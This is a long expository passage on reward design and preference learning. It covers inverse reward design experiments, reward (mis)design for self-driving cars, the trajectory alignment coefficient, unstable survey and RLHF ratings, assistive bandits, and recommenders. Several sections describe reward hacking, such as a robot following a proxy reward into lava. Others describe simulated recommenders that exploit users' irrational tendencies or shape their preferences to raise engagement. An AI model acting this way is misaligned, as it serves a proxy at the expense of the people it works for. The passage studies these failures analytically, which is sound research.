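Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on a robot in simulated grids. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps also had about 5% lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava cell.

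In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, including lava. Another version modelled reward hacking, in which a robot scores well on the written reward without doing what the designer wanted. The robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. If the proxy relied on the second sensor, a robot that followed it would head for the lava. A true reward based on the first sensor would have fitted the training equally well, and an IRD robot takes this into account by going to a target that both sensors identify.

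In both versions, IRD with cautious planning entered lava less often than a robot that obeyed the proxy, and the researchers call it reliable in these simple cases. They then replaced the indicators with 50 numbers for each cell, whose typical values depended on the terrain. IRD did about as well as before when the proxy was a linear function of those numbers, but all the methods did much worse when the proxy used a classifier that could label cells only as dirt, grass or target. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which discarded the evidence that the cell was unusual before the robot could use it.

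The researchers in these experiments picked the proxy rewards themselves, at random in the simple versions, so nobody filled Alice's role of designing a reward. Another conference reviewer called the problems "simple toy MDPs" (Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of such tasks) and wanted a real-world test with a reward that a person had supplied.

### Asking the designer about flights

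An uncertain robot could ask Alice a question instead of taking a detour. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) develops this idea with the example of a program that buys plane tickets. Alice wants cheap flights but would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward that penalises only the price, and the program picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. Satisfied, she doesn't notice that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. The next time, the program buys one because it is cheaper.

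Plain IRD learns from Alice's finished reward that the $7 flight was the best available, but not how she would rank the others. The active version asks her to choose between two reward functions that both ignore stops. One leads to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither is the flight she wants most, but when she chooses the second, the program learns that she dislikes flying overnight enough to pay more.

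Comparing inferior options can reveal a lot about what a person wants. If Alice never errs and chooses among five proxies that cause different behaviour, picking the best one has five possible outcomes, while comparing them two at a time can put them in any of 120 orders.

Mindermann and colleagues considered two kinds of question. Alice either picks the best of a small set of reward functions or sets the weights of a few features while the program fixes the others. The program chooses the question that it expects to be most informative:

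information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)]

H measures uncertainty. The program looks for questions whose answers it cannot predict but Alice could give confidently. Without the second term, it might waste her time by asking her to choose between two options she finds equally good, where her answer would be random.

In simulations with flights and grids, full IRD did better at first because one choice from a huge set is very informative. But even randomly chosen small questions overtook it after as few as five answers, and carefully chosen ones did better still. The simulated designer answered using the formula the learner assumed, with the same β, so these results show how well the questions work if people behave as the formula describes. No question about rewards can determine the value of lava if the training map has no lava in it.

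### Four premises

The method needs all of the following to be true, at least approximately:

1. A true reward function exists.
2. The designer knows it implicitly, well enough to recognise good behaviour.
3. The designer picks a proxy that leads to good behaviour in training.
4. The machine's set of candidates contains the true reward.

Whether people have such settled wants and know them is a question about people in general, not just designers. The other two premises are easier to test, by watching people write reward functions and examining the functions they have written.

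### Designing for one situation at a time

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had people do the designing. Engineers usually look for a single reward function that works in all their training situations, and often find that fixing the behaviour in one situation spoils it in another. The researchers let people write a separate reward for each situation and used the IRD formula to combine them:

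P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) · Π P(w̃_i | w, M̃_i)

The sign Π means that the robot multiplies together the likelihoods of the individual proxies.

Participants came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Thirty people designed rewards for five grids, and another 60 designed them for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants set the reward weights with sliders. Across the two studies, designing a reward separately for each environment took 51.4% less time on average than designing one reward for all of them together, and led to 69.8% less regret (reward lost relative to the best policy) in new situations.

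Part of the advantage came from treating the rewards as evidence. Applying the IRD formula to the single reward that people had written for all five grids also reduced its regret, though the separate rewards still did significantly better. This result gives some support for using IRD with rewards that people wrote.

Three further studies of 80 people each tested the method's limits. Designing separately helped most when each grid contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the trade-offs were trivial either way, and with all five, each grid was as hard as the whole problem. The time saving was clear with five grids but not with three, seven or nine. People were also faster on grids where many reward functions would produce the right behaviour, but the rewards they wrote for these grids did worse in new situations, because such grids leave more of the true reward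 undetermined, as in the example of Alice and the lava.

However, Ratner and colleagues showed every participant the route the robot was supposed to take. This let them measure regret exactly, but it meant that participants did not have to decide what they wanted. The results show that people can adjust a few weights until a robot follows a route they have been shown, and that they do this better when they work on one environment at a time.

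The combining formula also assumes that a designer's errors in different situations are independent. If Alice made the same oversight on every map, more proxies would only make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

### Finding the situations where a reward fails

Designers also have to choose which situations to test. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) presents a system that chooses for them. It infers from the designer's latest reward which true rewards are still plausible, then proposes the situation in which the designer's next attempt would best distinguish between them. Unlike questions about rewards on a fixed map, this could uncover a forgotten lava penalty, but only if the simulator includes lava.

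They tested it with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who wrote rewards for a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane. The reward was a weighted sum of six features, such as progress and distance from other cars. The experts revised their rewards over four rounds. The new situations came from the system, a random draw, or a rule that picked scenes with nearby cars and obstacles. This produced 36 designs.

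Nobody knew the experts' true reward, so He and Dragan counted how often the resulting car broke any of seven rules, for instance by crashing or leaving the road. Cars whose designers had worked with the system broke them least often. The scenes it proposed often looked easy. One designer's car crashed on an almost empty road with only two other cars, while crowded scenes caused fewer surprises because the experts had already dealt with the problems in them. The system also found near misses that the experts rated as bad driving even though they broke none of the seven rules.

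Even on a simplified task, these specialists kept writing rewards that failed in situations they had not yet seen. IRD allows for such failures because it requires only that each reward work in the situations for which the expert wrote it.

### Rewards that prefer a crash to a parked car

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten in detail, usually by corresponding with the researchers who wrote them.

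One of Knox and colleagues' tests compares a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Everyone would presumably rather leave the car parked. Seven of the nine reward functions for which they could do the calculation gave the crash a higher score.

To test the other two, they calculated how much risk a reward function accepts. Let p be the share of trips that must succeed for driving to be exactly as good as staying parked:

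G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. Then p is 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If each trip is 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car covers more than 55 km per crash.

None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than the researchers' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that. (One of the nine was for a racing game, so real-world standards hardly apply to it.)

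Thirteen of the 19 publications also rewarded good driving technique rather than good results. Some rewarded the car for staying in the middle of its lane, and one penalised changing lanes, which could discourage a car from moving away from an erratic pedestrian.

These findings are a strong argument against taking a written reward literally, but they don't refute IRD. A reward for staying in the middle of the lane can produce good driving on ordinary roads. If the training roads had no erratic pedestrians, an IRD car would treat the lane rule as doubtful when it encountered one.

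Knox and colleagues also asked how the researchers had arrived at their rewards. All eight teams that answered had used trial and error. They trained a car, watched how it drove, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. This is roughly how IRD assumes people choose a proxy.

### When a reward fits one algorithm

But the car that designers watch was trained with a particular learning algorithm, often only briefly. Serena Booth and colleagues examined the consequences in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). A reward can overfit, which Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues describe in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) as becoming over-engineered for one algorithm or one version of the environment.

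Overfitting is a problem for IRD because the formula includes the designer's model of how the robot turns rewards into behaviour, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume is nearly optimal planning. Suppose engineers lower the penalty for crashing because a half-trained car would otherwise learn to stay parked, and they keep the new penalty because the half-trained car now drives acceptably. An IRD machine that assumes near-perfect planning calculates that a car with such a low penalty would drive fast and accept some crashes, so it infers that the engineers wanted this. To avoid the mistake, it would have to simulate the engineers' training algorithm, which takes far more computation.

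The machine would also need a record of the conditions under which the engineers wrote the reward. Of the ten publications that Knox and colleagues studied closely, only one thoroughly described the reward function, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a trip.

### Scoring a reward before training

Designers could also check a reward against people's judgments before they train anything with it. Muslimani and colleagues proposed a measure for this in 2025, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A domain expert compares pairs of behaviours, and the coefficient measures how well the reward function's ranking agrees with theirs:

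σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the reward function and the expert agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that are equal only under the reward function, and Y is the number that only the expert considers equal. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% scores 4 on average, so the function ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably rank it below. If so, the person and the function disagree on one of the six pairs formed by the four options (a successful trip, staying parked, a crash and this policy) and agree on the other five, which makes the coefficient (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts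 every pair equally, so it is fairly high even though the one disagreement is about whether a car that crashes on one trip in ten should be on the road.

The researchers tested the coefficient with 11 people who work with or study reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent on a small grid should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Designing a reward for this is harder than it sounds, because a large reward for not being thirsty can make it best for the agent to stay by the water and go hungry. Participants saw a ranking of 12 behaviours and chose which of two reward functions fitted it better. They picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw a chart as well. Without the coefficient, more than half of them did no better than chance.

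Choosing between two finished reward functions is easier than writing one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. Participants watched 15 pairs of clips and learned which clip in each pair an expert preferred. After every change of weights, all 11 saw the scores their reward gave the clips, and six also saw the trajectory alignment coefficient.

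The researchers then trained agents on the finished rewards. Agents touched down on the pad 63% of the time if their designers had seen the coefficient and 20% of the time if they had not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but its size is very uncertain because the groups had only six and five people, with standard errors of 18 and 20 points. The work was slow for both groups, who changed the weights an average of 44 times with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

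The premise that designers pick proxies that work in training is most plausible when they can see what a reward does and revise it. The people who designed rewards for Ratner's robot arm could simulate the result of every change. The premise is much less plausible when designers write a reward in advance, even if they are experts. The participants with the 20% success rate never saw an agent trained on their reward, because training would have taken too long for the study, so they had to judge a formula by the scores it gave to old clips.

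The 2026 paper then fits the reward to the expert's comparisons automatically, by maximising a smoothed version of the coefficient. It reports that this matched or beat the standard Bradley-Terry method in three simulated tasks. With this approach, people have to judge behaviour instead of writing a formula for the reward.

### When the true reward is not among the candidates

Even a perfect designer can't write the right reward for a machine that has no way to represent what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by its colour. Its reward is a weighted sum of the amounts of red, green and blue in a cell. Lava is red, grass is green, and the target is yellow, which on a screen is red plus green. The value of the target must then equal the value of lava plus the value of grass, so any weights that make lava and grass both bad make the target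 worse than either.

Mindermann and colleagues gave a simulated designer a true reward that depended on combinations of features, while the learner considered only weighted sums of single features. The learner became very confident in its answer but did badly in new situations. Its confidence meant only that one candidate reward fitted much better than the others. When the learner could also consider combinations, it did well, even though its questions still used simple weighted sums.

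This undermines the kind of caution that saved the robot from the lava, because worst-case planning protects only against candidate rewards that remain plausible, and the true reward may not be among the candidates. Designers do leave things out. A driving reward that ignores passengers' comfort, to take an example from Knox and colleagues, gives the same score however hard the car brakes. A machine whose candidates all use the same features would not take braking into account either.

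Designers can add a feature, such as ride comfort, but only once they notice that it is missing. He and Dragan's system then recomputes what each reward the designer has already written implies about the longer list of features. If comfort made no difference in the earlier situations, its weight is uncertain, and the system can start proposing situations that test it.

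## Whether people know what they want

Inverse reward design assumes that Alice has a true reward function and knows it well enough to recognise good behaviour. The basic assistance game assumes much the same about the person in it.

### Four reasons for not being able to say

Someone may be unable to say what they want because they can't put it into words, haven't had the experience they would need to know, haven't formed a preference yet, or have no view on the matter. They may answer "I don't know" in all four cases, but what a machine could learn about their preferences is very different in each.

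Dorsa Sadigh, who studies how people interact with robots, told Quanta Magazine that anyone asked what a self-driving car should do would answer "collision avoidance". But a very safe car drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. They also wanted a smooth ride, and would notice within minutes if they didn't get one. IRD and assistance games both suit people who can't say everything they want, because people can reject a bad ride, or drive the car themselves, without being able to describe a good one.

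Russell doesn't know whether he would like durian because he has never tried it, but his sense of taste presumably already determines the answer, and he could find out with one bite. Suppose an apple is worth 2 to him every day, and a durian is worth either 10 or −10 with equal probability. If he eats an apple a day for 30 days, he gets 60. If he tries a durian on the first day and then sticks to whichever fruit he prefers, he gets 174 on average.

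If someone doesn't know whether he likes durian, a learner that assumes he knows his own tastes will misread him. With the rationality parameter β set to 1, seeing him choose an apple over durian once would lead it to put the odds that he dislikes durian at about 3,000 to 1, because someone who valued durian at 10 would almost never take the apple. Inverse reward design (IRD) also has trouble with him. If the training situations had no durian in them, a cautious machine would avoid durian as it avoids lava, and he would never find out whether he liked it. If durian was available in training and he wrote a reward function that ignored it, the machine would treat the omission as his judgment of durian, even though he didn't know enough to make one.

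In other cases, people have no settled preference to discover. Suppose a rater has to choose between a neutral and a candid chatbot answer about a controversial celebrity. She values both fairness and frankness but has never considered how they compare here. If her previous task was about biased news, she chooses the neutral answer 80% of the time. If it was about evasive politicians, she chooses it 30% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula scores the neutral answer 1.39 higher than the candid one in the first situation and 0.85 lower in the second. If the two situations are equally common, the neutral answer scores 0.20 higher, but that figure depends on the order of the tasks.

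A person with no view may answer at random, and a system learning from their answers will eventually infer that they value the options equally. But someone who is indifferent between two medical treatments has considered them and doesn't mind which they get, while someone with no view might mind a great deal once they learned what the treatments involve.

In the car passenger and durian examples, there is plausibly a correct reward function for the machine in an assistance game to find. If a person forms the preference while answering, or has none, there is no correct reward function to find, at least for that question. The machine's probabilities for the possible reward functions still add up to one, so it can come to assign a high probability to a preference that did not exist before it asked.

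### Opinions about a law that did not exist

George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked people in Cincinnati for their opinion of a fictitious 1975 Public Affairs Act, and about a third gave one. Far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had an opinion.

Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) used interviews with the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to some questions, such as whether the government should leave housing and electric power to private business, changed a lot, and about as much over two years as over four. Political scientists have argued about such answers since the paper was published.

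Converse concluded from this pattern that many people had no real opinion on the question, and he called their answers non-attitudes. Suppose the correlation between answers two years apart is 0.3. If people were gradually changing their minds, the correlation over four years should be about 0.3², or 0.09. But if 30% of people hold a fixed opinion and the rest answer at random every time, the correlation should be 0.3 over both periods.

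The political scientist Christopher Achen (1975) pointed out that the instability could come from the questions instead. If everybody has a fixed opinion but a vague question adds random error to each answer, the correlation can also be 0.3 over both periods. So Converse's data fit both a public in which most people have no opinion and one in which everyone has an opinion that the survey measures badly.

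Asking several questions about the same subject helps to distinguish these explanations, because random errors tend to cancel out. If each answer has a reliability of 0.3, the average of ten has a reliability of

10 · 0.3 / (1 + 9 · 0.3) ≈ 0.81

In *The Strength of Issues* (2008), Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder averaged answers to many survey questions. They found that people's views on broad issues were well organised and could be nearly as stable as party identification, one of the most stable attitudes in political surveys. This is probably the best evidence against the idea that most people have no political preferences. But it concerns broad leanings, and a machine may need to know what people want on specific questions. Someone can consistently favour smaller government and still have no opinion about who should run the power stations.

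### Building a preference while answering

Lichtenstein and Slovic discovered that people often choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. They came to think that people frequently have no existing ranking of the options. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued that people build one from whatever the task makes prominent, such as the prize when they have to name a price. Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler (1990) illustrated this with the baseball umpire who says of balls and strikes, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

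Choice-blindness experiments suggest that people can also defend preferences they never expressed. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had turned down, and asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. Some explained their choice by citing a feature, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

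A slight preference between two strangers' faces is easy to forget, so the result with faces is weak evidence about deeper values. But Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) ran a similar experiment with moral questions. They asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of statements, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When people went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of the view they had just marked. Some may have trusted what was on the page. Even so, a learner shouldn't treat a fluent explanation as proof that the person held the preference beforehand.

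### When raters contradict themselves

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* applies this older research to the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. In it, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that before deciding how to combine people's ratings, developers should find out whether the ratings express preferences at all. They describe a spectrum from answers that carry no information about a person's values to those that carry a lot, and recommend treating each kind differently. The last column of the table shows how they classified 44 cases in which someone gave the same chatbot reply different scores.

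| Kind of answer | Information about values | What to do with it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | None | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | Weak | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact, such as a rater who misread the task | None | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Some | Train on it | 1 |

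They propose four checks, in which a rater scores the same item at different times, scores the same request in different words, compares a pair of answers in both orders, or scores several items that involve the same value. Inconsistency over time suggests a non-attitude, and sensitivity to wording suggests a constructed preference. None of these checks would detect raters who each use a word consistently but mean different things by it. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting.

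The 44 cases come from PRISM, a collection of people's scores for chatbot replies. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. Ghafouri and colleagues call the first case a non-attitude because they can't think of any preference that would explain the scores. They call the second a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

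We can't tell from the 44 cases how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent. They started with 683 pairs of very similar exchanges that the same person had scored, and in 136 of these the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. But only 65 of the 136 pairs had identical replies, so in the rest the rater might have had a reason to score them differently. PRISM participants also score several models' replies to their opening message side by side, so a plain greeting could deserve 100 next to dull replies and 50 next to a warmer one.

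The researchers classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude. This is unsurprising, because they assigned the categories partly by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content, and they judged that nobody could hold one about a greeting.

The other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent apart from wording. Raters scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 71% of the time, and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, one request seemed clearly worse, but 8% of the time raters scored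 it as less harmful by more than 15 points. This is fairly direct evidence that wording affects some people's judgments, though it is based on seven pairs and one researcher's view of which requests were equivalent.

### The 18.6% figure

The paper's most striking claim is that leaving out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of requests. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme

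inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of the rater's scores

Suppose one rater gives five privacy requests scores of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, which have a variance of 800. Another gives the same requests 75, 80, 80, 80 and 85, with a variance of 10. If random sets of either rater's scores have an average variance of 400, the first rater's inconsistency is 2 and the second's is about 0.03.

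But these are scores for five different requests. A question about privacy law is less harmful than a request for help stalking somebody, and a rater who distinguishes them will score higher on this measure than one who considers everything about privacy dangerous. Li and colleagues deliberately wrote requests ranging from harmless to harmful, so much of the variance within a theme could come from raters recognizing real differences between requests.

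The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases verdicts towards permissiveness. But some raters may give high scores to everything in certain themes, which would make them look both stricter and more consistent.

To see how the majority verdicts changed, they repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted it as harmful if most scored it above 50. When they drew only from the less inconsistent half, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests. That is 11.3%, and they do not explain in their description of the simulation how they got 18.6%. Drawing only from the more inconsistent half changed 11 verdicts. The dataset also deliberately includes many borderline requests, whose verdicts are the easiest to reverse.

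The result shows that verdicts on borderline requests depend on which raters a developer keeps, but not that the excluded raters had no real preferences. Most raters' scores varied less within a theme than in random sets, as one would expect if they had some stable view of each theme. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters this way produces better reward models.

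### Is inconsistency a fair test?

Their formal framework assumes that someone with a genuine preference will almost always give the same answer to the same question. Under the Boltzmann formula, however, a person who picks the doughnut 7 times in 10 has a real preference for it but will give the same answer on two occasions only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Someone who picks at random will do so 50% of the time. The researchers suggest that raters who are consistent about 50% of the time probably have no preferences. A developer who applied this rule after only a few repeated questions would discard many people whose preferences are real but weak.

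People can also change their answers for good reasons, such as learning something or thinking again. And consistent answers don't prove that a preference existed beforehand. In the experiment where the digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, nearly everyone still offered more for the better of two wines. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) called this pattern *coherent arbitrariness*. The order of the prices made sense, but their general level depended partly on an irrelevant number.

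Inconsistency is better evidence of a missing preference when the same person answers exactly the same question many times, learns nothing relevant in between, and still gives answers that agree no more often than chance. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which might add about $250 to a $5,000 project. Letting raters say they have no opinion would also help, since Bishop's interviewers avoided most of the imaginary opinions by first asking people whether they had one.

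### The person who only wanted money

In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, Armstrong explains what can go wrong when a machine assumes people already know their reward function. For example, an AI asks someone what they really want, and they say money. It asks whether they are sure, and they say yes.

Suppose the AI starts with a 1% probability that this person values only money. It also assumes that someone who does would say "money" 99% of the time, and anyone else 1% of the time. After the person first answers "money", the probability rises to 50%. If the AI treats the confirmation as equally strong, independent evidence, the probability rises to 99%, and the AI starts maximising the person's money.

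Armstrong instead assumes that people have a collection of partial models of the world, each with clear preferences inside it. "Money" is a reasonable summary of what a person wants in ordinary life, where more of it usually brings comfort, security and respect. If the person gives that answer and then confirms it, the confirmation comes from the same partial model, so it adds almost nothing. The AI would instead describe cases in which money doesn't bring these benefits, such as being rich but unable to buy anything and despised by everyone. The true reward function then has to be constructed from the partial models, and Armstrong admits that this may fail.

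He accepts that the usual assumption is harmless in many cases. When a person is choosing between two train tickets, "the cheaper one" describes what they want well enough, because neither ticket changes what money can buy. The assumption becomes dangerous when a capable machine can create situations in which the person's description no longer applies.

IRD would avoid the crudest version of the mistake, since it relies on a stated objective only in the situations the person had in mind. But it assumes that the person has a true objective that also covers unusual situations. In Armstrong's account, someone who has never imagined being rich and despised may have no preference to report until the AI describes that situation, and how the AI describes it may influence the answer.

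### Helping people find out what they like

Russell replies in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that researchers can extend assistance games to people who don't know their own preferences. He cites *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019). A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, where the player has to balance trying new machines against returning to the best one so far. In the paper's version, the person asks for a machine, but the robot decides which one to play and may choose a different one. The person then experiences the reward, which the robot never sees and has to work out from what the person asks for next.

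If the person already knows what they like and only makes random slips, the robot can choose whatever they ask for most often. It will make a limited number of mistakes on average, however long the game lasts. The same strategy can fail permanently with somebody who is still learning. Suppose Russell would like most durians, but the first one he tries is rotten. He goes back to asking for apples, so the robot serves him only apples from then on.

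Chan and colleagues proved that a different strategy works in the long run if the person most often requests the option that has gone best so far. The robot usually serves whatever the person requests most, but it also serves each option from time to time, at longer and longer intervals. Russell then eats enough durians to discover that he likes them, and the share of meals at which he gets the wrong fruit shrinks towards zero.

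They also found that someone who learns badly alone can be easy to help. For example, a person might ask for the same option again if it was good last time and for a different one if it was bad. Without help, a person who follows this rule never settles on the best option. But when every outcome is either good or bad, the robot can infer from each request exactly how the previous one turned out. With the right strategy, it can then do as well as the best possible player who sees all the rewards.

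This reply works well for durian, because it lets the machine introduce people to things they would never have tried and does not require them to know their tastes in advance. But it assumes that each option has a fixed average reward for the person, that they notice the reward after trying the option, that trying it does not change how much they like it, and that they can try options repeatedly.

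Those conditions exclude many of the harder cases. Plenty of people dislike their first coffee and come to love it after 20 cups, so a robot that keeps serving coffee may be creating the taste it later satisfies. *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* raises the question of which of these preference-shaping situations a robot should guide people towards. The person's existing preferences may not be enough to decide this, and deliberately shaping preferences creates further problems.

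More recent models relax other assumptions. *AssistanceZero* (2025) allows for about 10^400 possible goals, but the simulated person's behaviour still depends on a goal they already have. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from one round to the next. But the whole sequence is fixed before the game begins, so the assistant can't affect it. In each round, the person still acts on a preference they already hold.

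Russell accepts that people's preferences can change. In a 2022 interview for *ai and uncertainty*, he said, "We are not born with fixed reward functions." But on the Future of Life Institute's podcast about his book, he also said that a person "has internally some overall preference structure", which the machine should help them realise. The reply to Armstrong depends on that structure covering the decisions the machine makes. Exploration can reveal a preference the person already has, but if it creates one, the machine has helped to decide what they want.

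### A flight, a career and the distant future

For a narrow task such as buying a plane ticket, people's preferences are well defined enough for a machine to treat them as a true reward function. Alice may say today that avoiding a stop is worth $5 to her and tomorrow that it is worth $4, so the exact figure is probably a constructed preference, but the difference will seldom change which ticket is best for her. She also knows enough to recognise a good ticket, and if she has never flown overnight, she can try it once. Narrow tasks can still involve difficult judgments, such as when a rater has to score how harmful a borderline request is.

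Now suppose Alice asks a machine whether she should have a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know beforehand what being a parent will be like for them, and that becoming one may change what they care about. Alice already has some settled preferences that affect the choice, such as wanting to stay near her own parents, and she can find out about others by looking after her sister's children for a week. But she can't try being a parent 20 times and compare the results, and she may come to have preferences she doesn't have now. So at most part of the decision has a true reward function, and she can't yet recognise a good outcome for the rest. A machine could help her with the parts she can find out about, but it should not present its estimate of the rest as a discovery about what she wants.

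Both assumptions are weakest for the long-run future of society. Few people have a settled view on how many people should live 1,000 years from now, or how far those people should alter their own minds, and changing the wording of a survey could easily change the answers. Nor can anyone try out a whole civilisation before choosing it. Nearly everybody would reject a future full of torture or one in which humanity had starved to death, and a machine could use these firm preferences to rule out disasters. It could not use them to pick the best of the remaining futures, because most people have not yet formed the preferences that would rank them.

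## Systems that exploit human weaknesses or change what people want

Developers often train systems to maximise clicks, viewing time or approval. Such a system can score higher by treating a weakness as a value, like a shop that sends more doughnuts to someone who regrets every one. It can also score higher by changing people so that they are easier to satisfy, like a robot that keeps serving coffee until its owner likes it.

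### A recommender that knows its users' weaknesses

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a system that picks one of 1,000 new videos for a user each day and scores a point if the user watches it to the end. Five numbers describe features that people care about, such as genre and storyline, and five describe tricks, such as cliff-hangers. Each user has five matching numbers for their tastes and five for the tricks that work on them. The chance that they finish a video is

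P = exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²)

where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between its tricks and the ones that work on them. Only tastes affect how much good the video does. Watching it is worth 10 − 100 · Δ_R², where zero is the value of doing something else instead.

Suppose the system can choose among three videos, and a user who stops partway gets nothing.

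| Video | Δ_R² | Δ_p² | Chance of finishing | Worth if finished | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry documentary | 0.05 | 0.75 | 45% | 5 | 2.2 |
| Celebrity countdown | 0.20 | 0.10 | 74% | −10 | −7.4 |
| Documentary with cliff-hangers | 0.06 | 0.30 | 70% | 4 | 2.8 |

A system that maximises viewing shows the countdown, although the user would be better off doing something else.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated users. A recommender that knew everything about the users and maximised viewing got them to finish about 77% of videos, but the average value to them was about −2.4. When another recommender chose the videos that best fitted their tastes, users finished only about 46%, but the average value was about +3. A recommender that started with no knowledge of the users had an initial success rate below 40% and slowly improved.

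Two more recommenders maximised viewing, but one started with information only about users' tastes and the other only about their irrationalities. They were equally good at getting people to watch. The one given tastes did less harm at first, then more as it learned which tricks worked. The one given irrationalities did the most harm at first, then less as it learned what people liked.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI, however powerful, is more dangerous if it has learned people's irrationalities than if it has learned their values. A system that has learned only what people like has to offer them something they like, while one that has learned only their weaknesses can only exploit those weaknesses. They therefore recommend that AI systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and deducing values from behaviour.

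The simulation doesn't really test this conclusion, because its formulas already assume it. In them, tastes and tricks have the same effect on viewing, but only tastes affect the user's welfare. The recommender's goal also matters more than its knowledge. The two recommenders that knew everything differed by more than five points of welfare because one maximised viewing and the other didn't. Hiding users' irrationalities from a recommender that maximises viewing only delays the harm, since all such recommenders drift towards a welfare of −2.4 as they learn.

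A recommender with a better goal could even use the dangerous knowledge to help the user. In the table, the dry documentary fits the user's tastes best, but the one with cliff-hangers does them more good on average because they are more likely to finish it. Learning values directly is also difficult. Armstrong himself helped to prove that a learner can infer people's values from their behaviour only if it already has assumptions about how people go wrong. The advice makes most sense for a system still in development, when its designers have not yet got its goal right.

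### When more engagement means less benefit

A platform can serve users badly even if its operators want only to make them happy. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self. After each post or video, the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one with probability p, which measures how "moreish" the content is. Otherwise the forward-looking self decides whether to stay. That self gets an average value v from each item while it is interested, and would get W from doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, it gains nothing more but has to wait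 until the impulsive self lets go. The expected number of items and the expected benefit are

items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p · W/(1 − p)

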